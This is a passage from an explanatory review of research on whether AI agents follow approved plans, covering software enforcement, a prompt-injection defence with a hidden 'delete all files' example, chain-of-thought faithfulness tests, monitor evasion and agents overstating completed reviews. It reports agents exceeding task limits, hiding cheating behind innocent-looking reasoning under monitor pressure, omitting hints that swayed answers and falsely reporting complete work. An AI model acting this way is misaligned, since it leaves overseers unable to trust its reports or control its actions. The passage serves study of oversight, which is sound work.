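If habits from training compete with the plan, developers could train agents to give the plan more weight. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, tried this with procedures written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. For example, the rule

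G(search → F cite)

means that it is always true (G) that a search is eventually (F) followed by a citation. Software checks each rule against the agent's log, with no language model as judge, and calculates

C = 1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

An agent that breaks one rule of weight 1, out of rules with a total weight of 4, scores 0.75.

Before training anything, Elkoussy and Perez tested seven language models on invented tasks with simple arithmetic tools. All seven did worst on the overall order of steps, which agrees with the ANCHOR result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got the right answer in 94.4 per cent of tasks but passed only 15.3 per cent of the checks on overall order. Checking only its answers would not have revealed that it had ignored the procedure.

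They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, on 300 examples. Half the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from getting the right answer and a quarter from matching the ideal sequence of tool calls. On 39 tasks with patterns absent from training, the compliance score rose from 0.628 to 0.803, and the number of correct answers rose from 3 (7.7 per cent) to 18 (46.2 per cent).

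The gain on unfamiliar patterns suggests that the language model learned something general about following procedures. But the experiment didn't separate the effects of the three rewards, and nobody has shown that the method works as well for large language models with real tools. Every procedure in the experiment was correct, so the training gave the agent no incentive to learn when to question one.

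*Plan Before Search* (2026) describes an agent that splits a question into parts, plans a search for each, and earns part of its reward when its later thoughts share enough words with the plan. The agent gets all of this part once the overlap passes a threshold, so copying the plan word for word earns nothing more. But this part depends on what the agent writes in its thoughts, not on the searches it runs, so an agent could learn to restate its plan more faithfully than it carries it out.

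Liu and colleagues advise developers to use compliance as one training signal but not to maximise it, because strict compliance would stop agents from skipping a useless phase or recovering from a poor plan. When a person has edited the plan, this freedom is welcome for some steps and dangerous for others. The manager probably doesn't care whether the agent lists the folders by name or by date, but the agent must follow "leave exports-old alone" exactly. A single compliance score weights both instructions equally unless somebody changes the weights, as Elkoussy and Perez's formula allows. Somebody must then decide, before the work starts, which lines of the plan the agent must never break.

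## Tests of software that makes execution follow the plan

An agent that reads its plan as text can depart from it at any step. Developers can prevent some departures by loading the plan into ordinary software that gives the agent one step at a time or blocks actions the plan doesn't cover. Tests so far suggest that such software controls the order of an agent's work much better than what the agent does within each step. The software also works badly when the plan is wrong.

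### No plan, a text plan and a plan run by software

Oota and colleagues compared three versions of the same agent. One had no plan, one received its plan as text, and in the third the plan determined the order of work. They used four benchmarks:

- ALFWorld, with 134 household tasks in a simulated home described in words
- Mind2Web, with 1,341 tasks on websites
- WebArena, with 204 more web tasks
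- SWE-bench Verified, with 500 real software bugs

The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, none of which is among the strongest language models available. The team ran most conditions three times.

The version controlled by software works as follows.

1. The language model reads a task, such as putting a clean mug in the coffee machine, and replies with the name of one of four planning modes.
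2. A router, which is a fixed lookup in ordinary software, starts the program for that mode. No language model takes part in this step.
3. The program asks the language model for a plan of the right kind. A simple one is to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in.
4. The program hands out the pieces of the plan. The language model chooses the actions for the current piece, and the program determines what comes next.

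The modes differ in how much of the plan exists before the work starts, which matters if a person is supposed to approve it.

| Mode | What the program does | What a person could read in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined | Hands out a fixed list of steps in order, with no revision | The whole plan |
| Sequential | Hands out one step, then lets the language model revise the rest | A first draft |
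| Hierarchical | Splits the task into subgoals, splits those again when it reaches them, and works through them in order | The main subgoals |
| Search | Runs up to four rival plans, each from a fresh start, and has a language model pick the best result | The rival plans, but not which one will win |

Search is possible only where software can undo everything between attempts, as in a simulated kitchen or a copy of a code repository. In the cloud storage example, the first attempt could permanently delete the invoices.

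### How often text plans kept their order

A program checked the text plans by matching each planned step to the agent's actions. A run passed only if every step the program could score appeared in the planned order, but the agent could take other actions in between. The table shows the range across the three language models.

| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
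|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22 to 45 per cent for the first three benchmarks, which excludes Gemma's 12.1 per cent on SWE-bench. The paper's text reports 66 to 69 per cent for WebArena, with plans averaging fewer than four steps, but the detailed results show 42 to 68 per cent and averages of five to seven steps.

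Longer plans failed much more often, but a strict test would produce that pattern even if agents never lost track. Suppose an agent keeps each step with the same probability q, so that a plan of n steps passes with probability qⁿ. On WebArena, plans of four or five steps passed 64.6 per cent of the time, averaged over the language models. The formula then predicts a pass rate for plans of six or seven steps of

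0.646^(6.5/4.5) ≈ 0.53,

which is also the actual average. The same calculation predicts 19 per cent for Mind2Web and 10 per cent for SWE-bench, where the actual figures were 21 and 11. Only on ALFWorld did longer plans do clearly worse than predicted, at 12 per cent instead of 28. On the other three benchmarks, the results fit agents that keep each step about 70 to 91 per cent of the time, whatever the length of the plan.

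Some of the failures may have been reasonable. Most of DeepSeek's plans on ALFWorld were sequential. Such plans are open to revision by definition, but an agent that sensibly revised one would fail the test. Execution rarely followed the order of hierarchical plans on the first three benchmarks (1 to 23 per cent), and it followed the order of search plans even less often (0 to 7 per cent). But a search plan lists alternative routes, so an agent that succeeds with one has no reason to try the others.

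It is also hard to say whether a given run kept to its plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here κ was 0.35, which implies that the two people would have agreed about 55 per cent of the time by chance. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other (κ was 0.31 and 0.34). The pass rates are therefore rough, but the difference between short and long plans is too large to dismiss.

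### The rise from 48 to 92 per cent

Oota and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4 completed 48 per cent of ALFWorld tasks with a text plan and 92 per cent when software ran the plan. The 92 per cent came from the search mode, which made an average of 3.3 attempts per task and kept one. Among the modes that made a single attempt, the predefined mode completed 56 per cent of tasks, the sequential mode 63 per cent and the hierarchical mode 84 per cent.

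Extra attempts do not explain the whole gain. The researchers also ran the agent without a plan three times per task and had the same judge choose a result. That agent completed 53 per cent of the tasks, and would have reached only 60 per cent if the judge had always picked a successful attempt when there was one. On SWE-bench, however, three attempts without a plan did slightly better than search for both language models tested.

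The 92 per cent also depends on hindsight, because the researchers picked the best of the four modes after comparing them on the same tasks. When the language model had to choose the mode itself, the success rate on ALFWorld was 72 per cent. The next table gives DeepSeek-V4's results on all four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | No plan | Text plan | Software runs the mode the agent chose | Best mode in hindsight |
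|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44% | 48% | 72% | 92% (search) |
| Mind2Web | 6% | 4% | 5% | 6% (search) |
| SWE-bench | 38% | 36% | 42% | 44% (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 46% | 47% | 46% | 58% (search) |

Three language models were tested on four benchmarks, giving twelve comparisons. A text plan raised success in six of them and lowered it in the other six, never by more than 4.4 percentage points. Letting software run the agent's chosen mode beat the text plan in ten of the twelve, with a median gain of 8 points.

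The predefined mode is the most relevant to editable plans because it is the only one in which a person could approve every step beforehand. Its median gain over a text plan was only about 2 points. The three largest gains all came with Gemma-4-26B, including a rise from 15 to 52 per cent on ALFWorld. With DeepSeek-V4 on WebArena, the predefined mode lowered success by 10 points. In the more successful modes, the agent writes or revises much of the plan as it works, or tries several plans.

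The language models were also poor at choosing a mode. Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, so that it used each mode as often as before but on random tasks. The model's real choices did not do reliably better than the shuffled ones. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt often helped, most of all with DeepSeek-V4 on ALFWorld, where success rose from 66 to 81 per cent in one setting.

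### What the software actually enforced

The researchers tested order in text plans by checking what the agent did. They did not apply this test to plans that software ran, which they counted as ordered by construction because the program's records show when it handed out each piece. The two results are therefore not comparable.

The difference matters because, in the predefined, hierarchical and search modes, the prompts for ALFWorld and SWE-bench described each piece as "a HINT, not a rigid script". The agent was to ignore it if it didn't match what the task needed. The software thus controlled which step the agent saw, but the agent could still do something else.

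Many of these plans were also left unfinished. The table shows DeepSeek-V4's results on SWE-bench for the three modes that follow a single plan.

| Mode | Steps planned | Steps completed | Plans completed in full | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 4.8 | 1.4 | 1% | 37% |
| Sequential | 3.8 | 3.8 | 100% | 40% |
| Hierarchical | 13.7 | 2.0 | 0.5% | 44% |

The hierarchical mode fixed the most bugs but completed only about a seventh of its planned steps. Nearly all of those runs would probably have failed the test for text plans, which requires every scorable step to be completed. The sequential mode's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because an agent can more easily finish a plan it may rewrite.

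So the gains may have little to do with following the plan. A program that hands out work in small pieces may keep the agent focused on one thing at a time, and the hierarchical mode also uses more language model calls than a text plan does. The study is good evidence that software can organise an agent's work better than a text plan can, but weaker evidence that agents succeed more often because they follow the plan.

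Better-looking plans also did not lead to more success. A language model graded the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing the results. DeepSeek-V4's text plans averaged 2.84 and its search plans 2.53, though search succeeded almost twice as often. Across individual tasks, the correlation between grade and success was never above 0.18, so the grade explained at most about 3 per cent of the variation in success. Most plans scored near the top of the scale, which makes a strong correlation harder to find. Still, the result resembles the experiment with six everyday tasks, where people trusted plausible plans whether or not they worked.

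### Three grades of enforcement

*Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) sorts tools for spec-driven development into three grades according to whether the agent could ignore their controls.

The weakest way to make an agent follow a plan is persuasion, in which every rule is an instruction to the language model. The next is front-loaded structure, in which the tool structures the spec and plan carefully but then mostly relies on the agent to follow them. Hartman places GitHub's Spec Kit in this category. The strongest way is to use controls that the agent cannot edit.

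Consort, Hartman's own tool, aims for the strongest grade. A program moves the work from stage to stage, and a person has to approve each decision before the work continues. Once a person has approved the spec and the list of tests, Consort freezes them and flags any attempt to delete or weaken a test. A task counts as finished only when the tests pass against a temporary copy of the real database, whatever the agent reports. These checks make it hard for an agent to pass by changing the tests, though it can still write poor code.

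Hartman argues that this should produce better software but has not tested this claim. The paper describes a planned experiment, and Hartman acknowledges the conflict of interest in comparing one's own tool with others. Hartman also concedes that the extra machinery isn't worthwhile for a throwaway prototype.

A single product can mix the grades. In Oota and colleagues' predefined mode, the software controls the order in which the agent receives steps, and the agent can't edit that order, but the software relies on persuasion to get the agent to do what each step says. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* describes a system that relies almost wholly on persuasion. Each task lists the files an agent may change, and a coordinating agent compares the files before and after each block of tasks. The rules require the coordinating agent to stop the work if it finds a change to an unlisted file. It recorded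 such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped the work in only four of those 11.

The same paper cites a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which pairs of agents wrote and reviewed scientific software in a loop. When only the prompt limited the number of rounds, the agents exceeded the limit, in one case reaching 67 rounds instead of 30. A program that counts the rounds and stops the loop at 30 prevents this.

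### Plans that run as programs

Software can enforce a plan more strictly if the plan is a program. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) developed this idea as a defence against attackers who hide commands in the web pages, emails or documents an agent reads.

The CaMeL system uses two language models. The first receives the user's request but none of the outside documents, and writes a short program to carry out the request. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. When a line requires reading a document, the interpreter passes the text to the second model, which can extract information but can't use any tools.

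Suppose a user asks the agent to send a colleague the report mentioned in some meeting notes. A language model writes a program that reads the notes, extracts the file name and the address, fetches the file and sends it. If an attacker has added "delete all files" to the notes, no files are deleted, because the program has no line that deletes files and the model never saw the notes.

The attacker could still replace the colleague's address with their own, and the program would run exactly as written but send the report to the attacker. To prevent this, the interpreter also records where each value came from and checks it against security rules before using a tool. A rule might forbid sending a private file to an address that came from an untrusted document.

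The same approach would partly solve the cloud storage problem. The manager's exception could become a condition in the program to skip any folder named exports-old. The program would still apply it forty steps later. But the condition would fail if finance renamed the folder, and the manager would have to be able to read the program.

A plan can also be a program with only a few possible instructions. *ARBITER* (2026) describes an agent that repairs services running on Kubernetes, a system that manages applications across many computers. The planner can choose only from a finite set of typed actions. Separate software validates the choice, saves the current state when necessary, changes only the declared target, and reverses the change if a warning condition occurs soon afterwards. This limits the damage from a bad choice if the action is reversible and the problem appears in time.

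### Checks when code is merged

Software can also inspect the result and reject it, instead of controlling the work. Grabowski designed a check of this kind, called a drift gate, for specs and code. Each part of the program has a spec that lists what the part must do and which other parts it may use. The gate works out from the code which parts actually use each other and compares this with the specs, much as a reflexion model does. Its response then depends on the kind of mismatch it finds.

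| What the software finds | Result |
|---|---|
| A file that belongs to no spec | Blocks the change |
| One part uses another without declaring it | Blocks the change |
| One part uses another's internal files | Blocks the change |
| A declared connection that the code never uses | Warns |
| A promised behaviour with no test | Warns |

This prevents only the kinds of drift the software can detect, although Grabowski writes that it makes drift structurally impossible. If the spec requires login sessions to end after 30 minutes but the code ends them after 60, the connections between the parts are still the same, so the comparison doesn't detect the mismatch. Only a test of the time limit would reveal it.

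*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) describes a later version that strengthens this point. A part can't reach the status "verified" until the software has recorded passing tests for its acceptance criteria. But somebody still has to write a criterion for the time limit and a test that actually measures it.

A drift gate also runs only once there is something to merge. That works for code, which nobody uses until the team accepts it, but it would be too late for the invoices.

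### Declared scopes

A scope limits what an agent may change but does not set the order of its work. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) presents a system for several coding agents working on the same program. Before starting, each agent declares which files or parts of files it will change and which others it might have to change.

A program called a broker then makes every edit for the agent. It carries out the edits the agent said it would make. When the agent first tries an edit it had listed only as possible, the software checks for conflicts with the other agents' declarations and allows the edit if there are none. It blocks all other edits. It can guarantee this only if every edit goes through the broker. If an agent can also write to the disk directly, the software may detect a disallowed edit only after it has been made.

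In a follow-up with the same main title, Nikolaev (2026) tested the system on 30 pairs of new features for existing programs. Half the pairs were likely to conflict. The study ran each pair three times under each of four policies, for a total of 360 runs. A run succeeded if each feature worked and the two worked together.

| Policy | Successful runs | Runs in which the agents took turns |
|---|---|---|
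| No declared scopes, agents work at the same time | 23% | 0% |
| Strict scopes, with all declared edits reserved from the start | 50% | 97% |
| Flexible scopes, with possible edits reserved only when needed | 22% | 40% |
| No declared scopes, agents always take turns | 50% | 100% |

Strict scopes more than doubled the success rate, almost entirely because they made the agents take turns. Telling the agents to take turns worked just as well and required no declarations.

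Under the flexible policy, the software stopped 46 of 90 runs because an agent tried to make an edit it had not declared in its plan. In 45 of those cases the agent had declared the right file but not the right part of it, and 15 of the edits were within ten lines of a declared part. Nikolaev attributes the blocks mainly to declarations that were too narrow and to the lack of any way to amend them. Of the other 44 runs, 20 (45 per cent) succeeded, which is close to the rate for agents that took turns.

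### Surprises and who approves a revision

The agents in that test learned things about the code that nobody knew when they wrote their declarations. Any plan fixed in advance can't take account of later discoveries, and this weakness grows with the length of the work. When a discovery means the next step no longer makes sense, software that strictly enforces the plan can only stop or carry out that step anyway.

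A plan can include instructions for surprises that somebody foresaw, such as "if anyone has opened the folder this year, stop and ask". For other surprises, someone has to be able to change the plan during the work, and the approval is then only as good as the rule about who may change the plan.

If the agent can revise the plan on its own, as in the sequential mode, the software enforces the agent's latest version, even though the manager approved only the first draft. If a person has to approve every revision, long jobs will again have the interruptions that plan mode was supposed to remove. Making revision impossible is not safe either. In one of Grabowski's early runs, an agent that had no way to request a decision deviated from the plan anyway and explained why in prose that none of the checks covered.

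Grabowski's solution is to sort revisions by how much they could break. Software accepts small or purely additive changes to a spec on its own and lists them for the person to read. A person must approve changes to the overall architecture or to a promise that other parts rely on. The software compares wording and can't judge meaning, so it treats some harmless changes as breaking. For example, it classed a revision as breaking when a language model shortened a spec from 55 lines to 50 but kept every promised operation. One such false alarm is safe, but enough of them would cause approval fatigue.

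When an agent works unattended, the software asks a person to approve a change after the agent has made it. The agent continues as if the change will be approved, and the software withholds the "verified" status until the person decides. If the person refuses, the agent has to undo the work that depended on the change. Grabowski considers this acceptable because the worst outcome is usually some wasted work. That is true of code in a repository, but an agent needs approval before it deletes invoices or sends emails.

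A language model can also decide in the person's place. Grabowski tried this on a small number-guessing game, where the reviewing model accepted a breaking change with a stated confidence of 0.70. The full records included the decision, but the closing summary of the run didn't, an omission Grabowski has since fixed. The same language model had written the work, so the reviewer may have shared the author's mistakes. With such a reviewer, the person audits the model's approvals instead of approving changes, and can do that only if the record is complete.

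### Faithful execution of a poor plan

None of these methods can show whether the plan is good. In Grabowski's number-guessing game, the code matched the specs and passed all 43 tests on the first attempt. A reviewer then compared the project with its original goal and found three gaps. The goal ruled out storing anything between games and using the network, but no test checked for either. The goal also described some messages and an exit code that the spec left out. The gate could not catch these omissions because it compared the code with the specs, which were incomplete. Two rounds of revision closed the gaps and another that the reviewer found later.

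Software can check some of a plan's facts before the work starts. *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) added steps that compare each document, from the spec to the task list, with the code it refers to. This can catch a plan that relies on a nonexistent function. Over 128 runs covering 32 features, the added steps raised the quality of the work, as judged by a language model, by 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, a small but statistically significant improvement. Such a check could confirm that exports-old exists and that nobody has opened it for two years, and the plan to delete it would pass.

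The content of each step presents a similar problem. Software can make sure that "remove the stale folders" comes after "list the folders", but it can't tell which folders are stale unless somebody has defined "stale". Software can enforce more of a plan when the steps are more precise, but a person then has more to read and get right.

Some protections don't depend on the plan. In Grabowski's system, a person can mark any part of a program as protected, and every breaking change to that part needs human approval, even if no other part relies on it. A similar mark on exports-old would stop the deletion whether the mistake was in the plan or in the agent's work. But the finance department would have to know that the folder needs protection and mark it before the agent starts.

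## Tests of whether a model's written reasoning shows what it will do

An agent can complete every step of an approved plan and still do something the plan left out, or give a reason for its choice other than the real one. In the cloud storage example, the agent might propose deleting exports-old because nobody has opened it for two years, when it actually chose the folder because deleting it would cut the bill most. A manager who knew the real reason might have asked what was taking up so much space. Compliance scores can't show why the agent chose an action, because they only compare its actions with the listed steps.

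Most research on this problem is about the *chain of thought*, the text that a reasoning model (a language model trained to work through problems in writing) produces before its answer. Researchers call this text *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer, and *monitorable* if someone can use it to detect a particular kind of behaviour. Developers hesitate to release the raw text, partly because competitors could train on it. A plan is written for a reader, so findings about the chain of thought only partly apply to it.

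### Planting a hint

The usual test of faithfulness has four steps.

1. Ask the language model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "a Stanford professor believes the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the language model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If the model switches its answer from B to C and its reasoning argues for C using only chemistry, the case counts as unfaithful.

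Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it had used only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's only 39 per cent, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not evidence of honesty. After a language model learned in training to exploit hints for a higher score, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

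Young ran a similar test on 12 language models that anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models and also varied with the hint.

| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The language model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert believed this answer | 53.9% |
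| The question's metadata contained this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The higher rates don't show that language models became more candid after 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier score. Young suggests that the difference comes from blunter hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly updates to the model. Classifying the same 10,276 cases a second way gave 82.6 per cent instead of 69.7.

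Young also searched for keywords in the private reasoning and in the answer shown to the user. The hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young concludes that language models suppress the information. But the prompt told them to select one answer and did not ask what had influenced them, so short answers may explain much of the gap. Even so, the result suggests that the plan a user approves may omit something the agent considered privately.

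*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For instance, a hint might prompt the model to reconsider an answer, and the text might then defend that answer with the reasons that actually led the model to choose it. Other tests change part of the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or reword it to see whether the exact wording carried hidden information. Davies and Bearman write in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) that no single test catches every kind of unfaithfulness.

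A different measure comes closer to what the reader of a plan needs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has other language models predict how the first one will answer a slightly changed question, with and without its explanation of the original answer. The benefit of the explanation is

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it (invented figures), the explanation improves their accuracy by 10 points. Anyone could test a plan this way by changing a fact that one of its reasons cites. If the manager tells the agent that somebody opened exports-old yesterday and the agent still plans to delete the folder, two years of disuse was probably not the deciding reason.

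### Measurements on current language models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier language models. Earlier that year, OpenAI had described its language models' reasoning as generally "easy to monitor".

In these tests, GPT-6 Astra performs a task and a second language model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The question might be whether a hint changed the answer, which steps Astra took, or whether its code cheats. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and output, or everything. Leaving aside some statistical filtering, its score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent would score 0.72, while one that flags everything would score zero.

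Monitors that saw only the reasoning did worse with Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter reasoning that leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty reasoning more often. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but it remained even in long reasoning for two kinds of task, including one about destructive actions. In those tasks, a change the researchers made to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the explanation in its reasoning appeared independent of that change.

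Monitors that saw only actions did better with the language model Astra than with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but not always because Astra was more open. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them more clumsily. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra.

The other leading developers also report difficulties. Davies and Bearman write that Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier language models, though Argon's reasoning remains legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful language models, although its audits find less unfaithful thinking in them. The companies use different tests, so nobody can use these reports to rank their models or measure an industry-wide trend.

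### Whether hard tasks force disclosure

A language model that has to write out its reasoning to solve a problem can't easily leave out the important parts. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper writes down most of the calculation, though not every passing thought. METR therefore asks whether the text contains enough for monitoring in practice, and its experiments suggest that it might. The multiple-choice questions in hint tests are a poor guide to problems that need written work, because following a hint takes no calculation.

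Other studies from 2025 support the argument. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scored reasoning on whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything needed to reach the same output. Leading language models scored high on difficult benchmarks. The researchers warn that these scores reflect how models behave by default, not how they behave when trying to evade a monitor. An OpenAI study by Guan and colleagues, whose tests the company later used on Astra, found that monitoring generally improved as reasoning got longer.

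But reasoning can be necessary for a task and still not disclose what a monitor wants to know. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, show why. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property of the output that the monitor cares about. Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing reveals about another. Then

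I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The left side is what the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt reveals. The first term on the right is the part about the property Y, and the second is the rest. Suppose an agent independently chooses whether to write its report as a table and whether to delete exports-old, and each choice is equally likely to go either way. If the reasoning states only the format, it reveals one bit about the output but nothing about the deletion (Y), so the equation reads 1 = 0 + 1. Anwar and colleagues also prove that reading the reasoning can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)), which is zero in this example.

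The argument also weakens as language models learn to do more without writing. OpenAI reports that Astra can do a greatly expanded set of tasks with its reasoning switched off. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way, measured in time, has grown roughly tenfold. An agent that moves 500 files to a new system probably still has to write down much of its thinking, but deleting a folder takes one command and hardly any thought. Written reasoning may therefore be least informative about the short, destructive actions that most worry a manager. However, OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions are obvious even without the reasoning, provided somebody checks the actions in time.

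An agent may consider the right issue in its reasoning and still not act on it. In a subset of the institute's simulated security exercises, chosen as likely to tempt Astra beyond the limits of its task, Astra considered those limits in every run but often exceeded them. Across a larger set, it exceeded its limits in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the exercises were simulated, which may have affected its choices. The institute reported in October 2026 that what a language model said about whether an action was harmful did not match what it did.

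### When training rewards reasoning that looks good

Penalising a language model in training for reasoning that exposes misbehaviour can teach it to hide its intention to cheat while it goes on cheating. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found this in 2025 when they added a monitor's verdict on the reasoning to the reward.

Anwar and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models with about seven billion parameters. One test used programming tasks with two visible checks and one hidden check. The model could earn the full reward by writing code that worked only for the visible checks. When the reward also depended on a monitor that read the reasoning, cheating fell for about the first 400 training steps. Then the model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and went back to cheating. In two other tests, on mathematics and on translating theorems into a formal language, the reasoning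 became misleading even when the reward didn't depend on a monitor, and adding a monitor made it more misleading.

Anwar and colleagues then had another language model rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4.

| What training rewarded | Programming | Mathematics | Formal statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task score and the monitor's approval | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
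| Both, plus reasoning that helps predict the output | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Rewarding the model for the monitor's approval made its reasoning look more complete in two of the three tests, but the monitor got worse at detecting cheating in all three. The text stayed almost perfectly readable, with ratings near 4. So reasoning can become clearer and seem more complete while misleading the monitor more.

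The extra reward in the last row comes from the mutual information in the equation above. It kept monitors accurate in programming and mathematics and largely prevented cheating there, but only reduced cheating in the formal statements. A language model can also exploit this reward by copying the answer into its reasoning, which makes its output predictable. When the researchers told a larger language model that the reward favoured predictable answers, the share of its reasoning with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8 to 55.1 per cent. However, they found little deliberate gaming. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) explores a similar reward for restoring monitorability after training has damaged it.

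Developers can't tell from the monitor alone whether such training has worked. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) found that models whose training differed only in its random starting point could end with the same low monitor score, even though some rarely cheated and others cheated almost all the time.

OpenAI has a policy against grading reasoning directly, but it disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally done so while training several released language models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. In an outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the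 concern the incident would otherwise have raised. Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8 per cent of reasoning texts to the reward while training its Mythos language model, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

Avoiding such mistakes may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra became harder to monitor.

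### From private reasoning to a plan

The training problem probably applies more strongly to plans than to private reasoning. Developers who try not to grade the reasoning still train on the text that users see, and a plan is part of that text. Suppose an agent intends to delete exports-old. Users approve the plan 95 times in 100 when it says "remove unused files" and 60 times in 100 when it says "delete exports-old, contents unchecked" (invented figures). If training rewards approval, it favours the vaguer plan, although the agent does the same thing in both cases. People in the experiments on faulty plans trusted plausible plans whether or not they were sound, so their approvals would be a poor training signal.

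Findings from hint tests apply to the reasons in a plan but much less to its steps. Software can compare the steps with what the agent did, but a false reason can go unnoticed. The scratchpad argument applies only weakly to plans, because an agent can work a problem out privately and then write a tidy plan that leaves out much of that reasoning, possibly including what the manager needed to see.

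None of the hint or monitoring tests above measured plans directly. The SPADE-Bench benchmark does compare an agent's declared plan with its later tool calls, but it deliberately puts the agent under pressure and simulates the tools, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026). That paper studies the report an agent writes when it finishes. Like a plan, the report is meant for the user, and the agent has similar reasons to make it look good.

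### Agents that overstate what they completed

Smyth and colleagues asked agents running on 12 language models to review collections of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. Each collection fit in the model's context, and the prompt asked the agent to report what its review had covered. Software then checked the log to see which files the agent had opened. This test was lenient, because it counted a file as covered if the agent had seen just one line that appeared in no other file.

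In 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file completely. It falsely claimed that 52.8 per cent of these incomplete reviews were complete, and didn't disclose the gap in another 27.5 per cent. About 55 per cent of all runs therefore ended with a misleading report. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

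The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of them, compared with 32.4 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8 per cent, but their users knew that there was more to check. Requiring agents to delegate work to other agents increased the number of files covered, but most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

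These rates don't show how often agents mislead people in ordinary work, because they come from only five scenarios, which the researchers made demanding after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged less serious misbehaviour, often overstated confidence or success, in 13.6 per cent of Astra's tasks and 19.5 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

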